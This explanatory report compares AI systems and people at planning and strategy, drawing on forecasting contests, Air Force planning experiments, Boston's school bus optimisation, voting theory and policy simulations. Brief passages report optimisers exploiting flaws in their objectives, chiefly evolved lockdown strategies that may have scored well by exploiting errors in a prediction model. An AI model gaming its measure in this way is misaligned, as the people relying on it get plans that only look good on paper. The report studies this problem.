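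| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, while the Claude models came near the bottom of the 19. With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor did measurably better than chance.

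The best model's lead over the managers is too large to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, with a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That comparison also sets the best of 19 models against the best of three people, and the top scorer in a larger group is more likely to have benefited from luck. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with the models alone on 26 newer projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0.63, and GPT-5-high, which is GPT-5 set to reason for longer, scored 0.69. These scores are still high, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the models' success as a group.

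The managers' pooled ranking was nearly useless at ordering mediocre projects, but the last column shows that it found the big successes about as well as the better models did, and much better than any of the investors. In their discussion, the researchers overlook the managers' result and give 50% as the best human figure. The measure is fragile, however. The ring and the vacuum cleaner together raised 78% of the top five's money, so the score depends mostly on whether a judge placed both in the top five.

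Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. This average was calculated afterwards, and people who could question the model while they worked might have done better.

### A rule with one variable

The tournament had no scripted baseline, but the published list of projects makes it easy to try one. A simple rule could rank every physical product above every app, website or other software, and order the projects within each group at random. On the 30 projects, this rule would put 69% of pairs in the right order and have an average rank correlation of about 0.54. It beats all the human judges on both measures but falls well short of the best models.

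A rule like this is easy to find in hindsight, but it would also get 67% of pairs right on the 26 newer projects, with a correlation of about 0.50. It is worse at finding the biggest successes, and on the first set would capture only 42% of the top five's money on average. So the best models' predictions drew on more than the difference between a gadget and an app, while the investors would have done better if they had started from that difference.

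The tournament is weak evidence that good judgement requires weighing many factors at once, because a single yes-or-no fact predicts the outcomes fairly well and the researchers did not vary the number of facts. They cite more direct evidence from an earlier study by Heshmati and Csaszar, in which MBA students who considered more distinct factors were better at predicting success on Kickstarter.

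Crowdfunding success is a real outcome, since thousands of strangers decided it with their own money. It measures how much a product appeals to customers within a few weeks, but it does not show whether the company will deliver the product, make a profit or survive competition from a cheaper copy. The judges also had no influence on the result, whereas a strategist usually has to carry out the plan. Csaszar and colleagues accept these limits and compare their setting to fruit flies, which are convenient for biologists to study. They do not claim that AI has had a victory in strategy equivalent to Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

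### Bots and professional forecasters

Forecasting contests cover a much wider range of events and have stronger human competitors. On the website Metaculus, people and bots (AI forecasting programs) estimate the probability of events such as a company filing for a stock-market listing by a certain date. Its main public contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to both.

The bots have risen quickly in the rankings. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Bots from specialised companies have since done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading the summer 2026 Cup on 20 August, with people second and third and bots fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots, but had written a year earlier that language models could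 not compete with the best people. In November, the blogger Alexander cited the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) as an example of AI forecasters now equalling or beating the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

A high ranking depends partly on answering many questions, and a bot can easily answer all of them. In each of those three earlier Cups, only about 50 people answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and everyone who finished above Metaculus's own bots was among them.

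A separate comparison avoids this by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval spring results* reports that in spring 2026 the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions set for the bots. Wilson (2026) reports the latest round in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Period | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
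| July to September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points are logarithmic. A lead of 20 points means roughly that the professionals gave 61% to something that then happened, while the bots gave it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to 50.1% against 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 93% of the time, so the result is a tie.

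Wilson also ranked the forecasters individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points. Picking the ten bots with the best results slightly favours the bots, since some of the ten will have been lucky.

A second benchmark gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the importance of the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the benchmark includes questions that a climate database can settle, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, and few about the kind of novel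 political crises its clients ask about. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy the prices on betting markets. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its first objection is sound and applies to some extent to Metaculus too.

The bots have at least caught up with very good professional forecasters on questions that get clear answers within a few months. These forecasters are a far better human baseline than the managers and students in the venture tournament.

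### Eight seconds or sixteen minutes

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) near its Nellis base in Nevada. Software companies built AI planning tools, and officers solved the same kinds of problem without the tools. Both produced courses of action, which are outline plans for a mission. All the figures come from the Air Force, which runs the programme and would like it to succeed.

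| Experiment | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | AI seven times faster | AI made no more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, choosing weapons for targets | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. AI: 10 in about 8 seconds | Officials disagree |
| DASH-3, wider plans across air, sea, space and other domains | People: about 19 minutes. AI: up to 90% faster | People: 48% of plans usable. Best AI tool: 97% |

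The figures for DASH-2 work out to one plan every 0.8 seconds for the AI and about one every five minutes for humans, a 400-fold difference. The quality of the plans is harder to establish. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), the Air Force's own account, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the project, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). For example, he said a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The companies had only two weeks to build their tools.

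Such errors are a problem because they are subtle and somebody has to find them. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. A tool with both properties would produce more than 1,800 invalid plans an hour, and its useful speed would be limited by how quickly users could check its output.

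DASH-3 is the best result for AI. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the 48% for people in general and the 97% for the best of several AI tools, but the Air Force has not published an average for the tools. One officer who took part thought that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions".

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, qualified the result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the officers unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missiles and jammers, and the officers often forgot or misremembered the details under pressure. The company behind the winning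 tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so its software could use them.

This is some of the most direct support for the idea that AI plans better because people cannot hold enough in mind. The officers had too many new facts to remember and too little time, while the software stored them all. Better equipment could also ease this problem, because an officer with a searchable database would not need to remember a jammer's success rate.

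Weather complicates the comparison between DASH-2 and DASH-3. The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, and people announced events such as an airfield closure by hand. The 97% therefore comes from an experiment that only partly tested the factor behind Claude's example of a bad plan.

"Usable" is also only a minimum standard, like the hospital constraint on the bus plans, so it doesn't show whether the best human plan was better than the best machine plan. Ohlund said that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

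Later experiments have not filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force tested several tools together, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions, though the data analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* also gives no figures for plan quality. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the programme is moving on to ambiguous problems where officers must "weigh trade-offs" and no answer is perfect.

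### What a good forecast leaves undecided

A strategist has to think of options, predict what each would lead to, choose among conflicting aims, and carry out the plan while other people respond to it. The venture tournament and the forecasting contests test only prediction. DASH tested the production of options, and the evaluators checked whether those options would work. None of these tests involved choosing between two good plans that served different aims.

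Critics of AI strategy think the missing parts are the important ones. One reason, from Felin, is that strategy needs new causal theories, and no data about such a theory exist until somebody has tried it. Csaszar and colleagues give two more. In many strategic situations nobody knows the probabilities, partly because the strategist's own actions will change them. Some of what an experienced manager knows may also never have been written down, in which case no model could have learned it from text. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the critics' view, since Kickstarter projects come with tidy descriptions and quick outcomes.

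Even an excellent forecaster may not answer the questions a strategic decision depends on. A town deciding whether to close a bus route needs to know what will happen if it does and if it doesn't. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. The effect of closing the route may also depend on how others react, since a minicab firm might move in. In the simulated football league, success against predictable clubs was a poor guide to success against clubs that reacted.

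But prediction alone can decide many strategic choices. Much of the theory of business strategy holds that a company earns unusual profits only by luck, which it can't control, or by judging the future value of something better than its rivals do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that demand for buses will rise, and the bus town can build a second depot that will gain it £10 million if demand rises and lose it £5 million if it doesn't.

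| How the town decides | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Always builds | £1.0 million |
| Follows a forecaster who is right 60% of the time | £1.2 million |
| Follows a forecaster who is right 80% of the time | £2.6 million |
| Follows a perfect forecaster | £4.0 million |

In the third row, the town builds and gains in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, and builds and loses in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The better forecaster is worth more than twice as much as the weaker one, and this gain requires no new theory or persuasion. Choosing which companies to buy or which research projects to fund is often similar, as long as the candidates are already known and everyone wants the same thing from them.

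AI systems can also use prediction to do some of the other parts. A system that can forecast the result of any plan can generate thousands of plans and keep the ones with the best forecasts. It can also predict how an opponent will respond. The Stratego program Ataraxos planned successfully against a human champion by guessing hidden pieces and playing out the replies. The critics' list will get much shorter if AI forecasts become reliable for plans that nobody has tried.

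It would still be necessary to choose among conflicting aims. The depot example avoids that choice by counting everything in pounds, but a town that also cared about noise and waiting times would have to decide how much weight to give each. Checking the forecasts would also be difficult, because the town will see only what happens after the decision it makes, not what would have happened after the other one.

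## Ask whether a governing problem can be handed to an optimiser

Even a town with perfect forecasts for every bus plan would still have to decide which plan it wanted. How much of that decision it can hand to software depends on five questions, best asked in this order:

1. Do the people affected agree on the objectives, and on roughly how much each one counts?
2. Can anyone measure those objectives?
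3. Is there a trustworthy model of what each plan would lead to?
4. Will people change their behaviour in response to the plan, and does the model allow for that?
5. Who has the authority to choose a plan, and to change it later?

Asking first whether people agree on the goal saves effort, because an accurate model of bus costs is of little use to a town that can't agree whether the aim is to save money.

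### Fifty fewer buses in Boston

Boston's school district used an optimiser on two related problems, keeping one solution but dropping the other within weeks.

The district ran more than 600 buses over 45,000 miles a day, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. It held a public competition for a better way to plan the routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps: assign students to stops, join the stops into routes, and assign buses to the routes.

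The savings come from using the same bus for several schools. Suppose one school could use three buses that finish too late for another trip, or four that finish in time to serve a second school. If the second school also needs four buses, the first option takes seven buses in total and the second takes only four. The software therefore prepares several sets of routes for each school and searches for the combination that reuses buses best.

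The new routes cut the fleet by 7%, about 50 buses, and saved up to $5 million a year. The software also led the district to change a policy. Students had been expected to walk up to half a mile to a stop, and when the district learned that shorter walks for younger children would cost very little, it cut the limit for most students to a fifth of a mile. Route Fifty (2019) reports that staff were still running the program every summer in its third year, then adjusting the routes by hand.

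School bus routing suits an optimiser because hardly anyone objects to fewer buses if the service stays as good, the district can count miles and dollars, and a bad route shows up within days. Somebody still has to check the constraints. In 2023 Louisville, Kentucky, used routing software from AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of the Boston work, and some children faced long walks to their stops. A researcher told Fortune (2023) that these walks might have been "algorithmically correct", but that parents would not want them at six in the morning.

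### 125 start times

Boston's schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so they could share buses. Once the district could work out what a different timetable would cost, it asked the same team to propose new start times for all 125 schools. Joi Ito lists five objectives in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*: later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, priority for special education, a fairer spread of good start times, and no increase in cost. The decision variables were the 125 start times. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, writes in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that the software took about half an hour to search some 10^120 possibilities.

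| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students leaving after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | about 54% |

Under the proposal, about 54% of students in each of the other major racial groups would also have had the popular slot. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated further savings of $12 million a year.

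The school committee approved the plan in early December 2017, and families protested as soon as they saw the new times. The plan would have changed start times at about 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the new times had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

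The official objectives gave too little weight to keeping things as they were, though an optimiser could have given it more. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) penalises changes to a school's start time according to the number of minutes moved, and compares ways of sharing the disruption among schools. Moving one school by 120 minutes causes less total disruption than moving three schools by 50 minutes each, but it is much harder on the school that moves. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed a simple constraint that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next.

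The way the district measured fairness was also a problem. It compared start times across racial groups, but the same start time can be much harder for one family than for another. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, pointed out that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, and would struggle to arrange or pay for care after a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55.

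The cost model seems to have been sound, since the routing savings had already appeared, but some of the results were hard to explain. WBUR (2017) reported that the Henderson, a school with medically fragile students, was due to open much earlier, although it was a high school and the district had promised exceptions for schools like it.

The committee had the power to approve the plan but could not make families accept it. Goodman notes that a family with a complaint had no way to ask how a small change for its own school would affect the rest.

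Bertsimas and colleagues blame the size of the changes for the opposition, while Goodman blames the political process. She thinks that families who could have tried the model early might have chosen more stability, even if that meant less equity. Ito had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, in a district where about 15% of students were. He came to think that the new timetable was better on the whole and that people would have agreed if they had understood its aims. The NAACP's opposition makes that doubtful. But the protests were a poor measure of what the whole city wanted, because families who stood to gain had less reason to turn up.

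### Problems that nobody can state in advance

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that most public policy problems are "wicked". They meant, among other things, that nobody can fully state such a problem before trying to solve it, that planners have no rule for when to stop, and that every attempt has consequences planners can't undo. Poverty was one of their examples. A planner who thinks a weak economy causes poverty faces a different problem from one who thinks a lack of skills does, and choosing between these explanations largely determines the policy.

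Boston's start times fit this description well. Many families discovered how much they cared about stability only when they saw a timetable without it. But the bus routes, which the same researchers worked on for the same district, were not wicked in this sense. One department can therefore have both kinds of problem, and separating them first helps it decide what to hand to an optimiser.

Rittel and Webber's argument also applies to human planners, because they have to act on some statement of the problem. It is a much stronger objection to stating the problem once, solving it and announcing the answer than to using software that people can rerun each time they change their minds.

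### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose a town's three councillors agree on every fact about the bus plans from the start of this report but rank the plans differently. Plan A is cheap with low coverage, D is expensive with high coverage, and B is in between.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed, who wants to save money | A | B | D |
| Brown, who wants a compromise but would rather spend than cut | B | D | A |
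| Clark, who wants a full network or else the full saving | D | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats D by two to one, and D beats A by two to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no "will of the council" for an optimiser to maximise. If the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

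The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can remove this difficulty altogether. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

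Cycles need not be common. If three people rank three plans at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, though it rises with the number of plans. If each councillor preferred plans closer to their own ideal budget, a cycle would be impossible and the middle councillor's favourite would beat every other plan. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings. A council could ask for scores out of ten and add them up, but it would then have to assume that one councillor's seven means the same as another's, and that nobody exaggerates.

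Somebody must therefore choose the rule for combining people's wishes before any optimiser can start, and two reasonable rules can produce different winners. This doesn't favour human government over software, because the theorem applies to parliaments too.

### When a measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People now usually quote a later form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the bus town pays its operator for punctuality, drivers can improve the figures by skipping stops.

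The same thing can happen without cheating. Suppose the town's estimate of each plan's benefit contains an error, and the errors vary as much as the true benefits do. If both follow a bell curve, the plan with the highest estimate will on average have only half the advantage over an ordinary plan that it appears to have. Searching through more plans finds a winner with a higher estimate and usually a larger error, so a better optimiser makes this problem worse.

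Measuring is still worthwhile despite Goodhart's law, because some measures are hard to fake, and a town can audit the results, change its targets or keep one measure back as a check. These remedies need someone outside the optimiser to notice when a measure no longer reflects its purpose.

### Taxes on simulated workers

The best-known attempt to optimise a government policy with AI had to deal with deliberate gaming. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. An AI planner sets the income tax rates for each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn by trial and error what pays best after tax, and the planner learns which rates produce the best result for society.

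This design answers an objection by the economist Robert Lucas, that data about behaviour under an old policy are a poor guide to behaviour under a new one. The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation adapt to whatever taxes they face. They even learned to avoid tax, because the planner set high rates for middle incomes and lower rates above them, so a worker could pay less by concentrating two years' income in one.

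Suppose the rates were zero on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120 and 10% above that. A worker who earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay 144 in total. One who earned 20 and then 300 would pay 86.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a very simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the two gave nearly the same taxes. In the richer economy, the planner did better despite the tax avoidance.

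| What the planner maximised | Gain over the Saez formula, 4 workers | Gain, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' well-being, with more weight on the poor | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

Both objectives are fixed scoring formulas, like the one for the simulated football clubs, and which taxes score better can depend on the objective chosen. The Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes on the first objective, but often lost to it on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the planner's results also depend on the choice of objective, and that they leave out any behaviour the simulation does not allow. Real taxpayers can also emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the government out.

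The researchers tested one of these tax schedules on people in an earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020). Paid participants played a simplified version of the game, and the AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez taxes did. This is encouraging, but earning coins in an online game is very different from earning a living. Zheng and colleagues write that their results are not ready for use as real policy, and *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up on pandemic policy, says the same of its own results.

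Newer versions use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model sets the taxes and others play workers with different personalities. Its taxes produced about the same social welfare as the Saez formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports more equality with little loss of productivity. Both papers tested their taxes only on simulated people.

### Evolving a lockdown

*From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2020) presents the work behind Cognizant's pandemic system, with its two-objective Pareto front. The researchers trained one neural network on public data to predict infections from the restrictions in force in each country. They then evolved other networks to choose restrictions, testing each against the first network's predictions. The system tried to limit economic damage simply by keeping restrictions few and mild.

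In the simulations, closing schools and workplaces mattered most. Many of the evolved strategies also switched restrictions on and off, for example by opening and closing schools in alternate weeks. Miikkulainen and colleagues call this creative, and suggest that it amounted to opening schools for fewer days a week, an option the software did not have. The switching could also have scored well because of an error in the predictions, which optimisers tend to find, since the predictions were based on what governments had done and few had tried anything similar.

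Counting restrictions is also a crude measure of harm, since a month without school and a month without concerts do not harm a family equally. The procedure was meant to include applying the best strategy in the real world and learning from the result, but this step never took place because no government was using the system. The researchers described the system as a proof of concept and left the choice of trade-off to people.

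### A rule that people voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) came closer to governing real people, and let those people decide what counted as a good result. In their game, four players each receive coins every round and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule decides how to share it out. One player always gets ten coins, and the other three all get the same number, between two and ten.

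Suppose the rich player has ten coins and gives five, while the other three players have four each and give all four. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows what each player would get back under three traditional rules, and how the AI's rule did against each of those rules when new players tried both and voted.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
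|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins given | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

The system first learned to imitate how thousands of people had played and voted. It then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. The researchers tested the result on real players and repeated the process. The winning rule resembles the last one in the table, except that it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half of what they have.

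Training on data from real people mattered. When Koster and colleagues trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, it favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich one stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. In a direct vote between the two systems, 57.2% of people preferred the one trained on human behaviour.

The AI's rule also beat human referees. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to share out the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule by 63.3% to 36.7%. Referees with an hour's training are a weak human baseline, though they had a good incentive and could take each player's earlier behaviour into account, which the AI's rule could not.

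This is the best evidence that an AI system can find a policy people want, because the votes came from players with real money at stake. Each vote was between only two rules, so Arrow's cycles could not arise. The AI system's rule depended on only a few quantities, and its advantage came from searching many possible rules and learning how people react to them. In the most unequal version of the game, the AI system's rule did no better than the third traditional rule. Koster and colleagues warn that a system which maximises votes may neglect minorities, and say their results do not support "AI government".

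### Where governments already rely on optimisers

Governments and public bodies hand some decisions to optimisers with little controversy. Across much of the United States, electricity grid operators use solvers to decide, about every five minutes, how much each power station should produce. The aim is to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. Nearly everyone accepts that aim, meters measure the results, the physics is well understood, and regulators have approved the rules. People argue about pollution elsewhere, and the outcome enters the solver as a price or a limit.

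Kidney exchange is a more surprising case because lives depend on it. Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a match. Two such pairs can swap donors. Suppose pair 2 could swap with pair 1 or pair 3, and pair 3 could also swap with pair 4. If a hospital arranges the swap between 2 and 3 first, it gets two transplants, and pairs 1 and 4 have no one to swap with. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives four transplants. With hundreds of pairs and three-way swaps, people can't find the best set by hand, so national programmes in Britain and elsewhere use integer programming.

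This problem also involves value judgements, such as how much priority to give a child or a patient who is very hard to match. Doctors and officials settle those questions beforehand and apply the same rules to everyone. Each patient can also refuse a proposed transplant, whereas a family in Boston could not refuse a start time.

Even in these systems, people adapt their behaviour to the rules. During California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, traders at Enron and other companies exploited the market's rules, in some cases collecting payments for relieving congestion that existed only on paper. The economist Alvin Roth, who helped to design kidney exchanges, has warned that hospitals may match their easiest pairs themselves and send only the difficult ones to the shared pool. In both cases, the organisers changed the rules and watched the participants more closely rather than going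 back to planning by hand.

### Showing people the options

When the aims are not settled, software can still find the good plans and leave the choice to people. Delarue and Martin, who had worked on Boston's timetable, tried this in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, they used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They then narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand that were good enough, and gave officials a spreadsheet in which they could tick the constraints they wanted and see the best options left.

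The officials chose a timetable with three start times. It also had many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time so that teachers could train together, a benefit that an optimiser set to minimise only bus costs would not have accounted for. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' own paper, reports that the district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year.

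INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of the elementary-school families and staff who answered a survey approved. But a student project at Georgia Tech (2023) found that families' average satisfaction was only 3.26 out of 5, and 2.98 among African American families.

San Francisco was also an easier case than Boston. A new state law required later starts, and the schools were teaching online when the district made the decision, so families had less of a routine to disrupt. The better process probably helped, but we can't tell how much from only two cities.

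Choosing from thousands of plans is tiring, and a language model might do some of the work. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4,938 Pareto-optimal timetables for university exams, each with 13 measures, such as how many students had two exams at once or three in a row. An expert described a good timetable in plain language and separately ranked 11 of the timetables. The language model received the description but not the ranking, and its task was to pick a timetable the expert would like.

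In one method, the model proposes a weighting, is shown the timetable that scores highest under it, and is then asked for a better weighting. The other is a tournament, in which the model picks a favourite from each of 24 random batches of 32 timetables and then a winner from the favourites. Across exams, flights and headphones, both methods generally did better than picking at random, weighting all the measures equally or giving the model the whole list at once. The tournament was more dependable. But its batches include only about one exam timetable in seven, so in most runs the expert's favourite is not among the candidates.

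Jovine and colleagues also asked other people to choose from the same written descriptions. The best did very well, but many picked something the expert had not ranked, which the language models did less often. With only four people per task, this is weak evidence that a model understands someone's wishes better than another person would, but it does suggest that a written description leaves out much of what its author wants.

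The system chooses for one person, and its choice is judged by that person's ranking of the options. A town could run it once for every resident, but the town would then have thousands of different favourites and would still need a rule for combining them.

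## Design a test that would settle the question

To find out whether AI plans better because it can weigh more variables, researchers would have to give AI systems and people the same planning tasks and increase the number of variables. A city could use its own budget as the task. The comparison would need six precautions to be fair, and two further tests to show whether the number of variables made the difference.

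The main danger is that the experiment measures something other than planning, a flaw researchers call a lack of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 32.4% included a human baseline, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The tests date from 2024 or earlier, so practice may have improved since.

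### Fix the problem before anyone plans

Before anyone submits a plan, the organisers should write down the decision variables, constraints and objectives, how they will measure each objective, and what result will count as a win. Otherwise they could choose a measure afterwards that favours one side, perhaps without meaning to. If the AI and the people are equally good, the AI still has a 97% chance of coming out ahead on at least one of five unrelated measures.

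Fixing the objectives also removes the part of a strategist's job that involves deciding what matters, and AI may be weaker at that part. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Mythos 5 made "poor choices around which metrics of success to focus on" in an open-ended research task. So the experiment needs a separate round in which planners receive only a brief in ordinary language and choose their own objectives. A program can't score that round, so a panel would have to judge the plans without knowing who wrote them.

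METR's more recent results are a good reason to report the two rounds separately. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's set. On the original set, the best models' time horizon had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and that training has brought gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

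The models did less well when success was hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year ago. The two claims about evaluation design are hard to reconcile, but under either one the models are further behind on judgement than on code.

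Judges in the open round may also reward good writing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a general check that measures of the same ability agree with one another and can be distinguished from measures of other abilities. Here, the judges' scores should correlate more strongly with the plans' later results than with separate ratings of their writing style.

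### Give both sides the same job

The AI should face teams of experts who have the same information, time and software, because small differences in these conditions can reverse a result. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about pictures. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports on tests of this kind. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but omitted the number of participants.

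The organisers have to say which humans they mean, because a human baseline can give the false impression that there is a standard human ability, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That would suit a question about people in general, but this claim is about strategists.

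*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, is a closer model. It recruited 24 experts and paid them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they started. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same limits on time and computing and the same AI coding assistant. The best human attempt became the expert baseline, a demanding standard that is fair only if both sides get the same number of attempts. With one attempt, an AI system that is as good as each of two experts would beat both only a third of the time.

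*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two problems in a comparison of people working with and without AI help. On one set of questions, the unassisted group had an average of 7.26 answers per question and the assisted groups had about 3.15. The researchers took the most common answer to each question, so the unassisted group looked better just because more people had voted. (If each person is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%.) On another set, the marking program silently dropped 25.8% of the unassisted group's answers, because people had typed things like "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE", but only 0.08% of the answers from one of the assisted groups.

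Two more competitors would be easy to add. The first should be a solver working on the same problem, which an analyst would write out as mathematics. If the solver does as well as the AI system, the city could have got an equally good plan from older software. The second should be a scripted baseline, which is needed to tell whether the task was difficult. It could take last year's budget and change every line by the same percentage.

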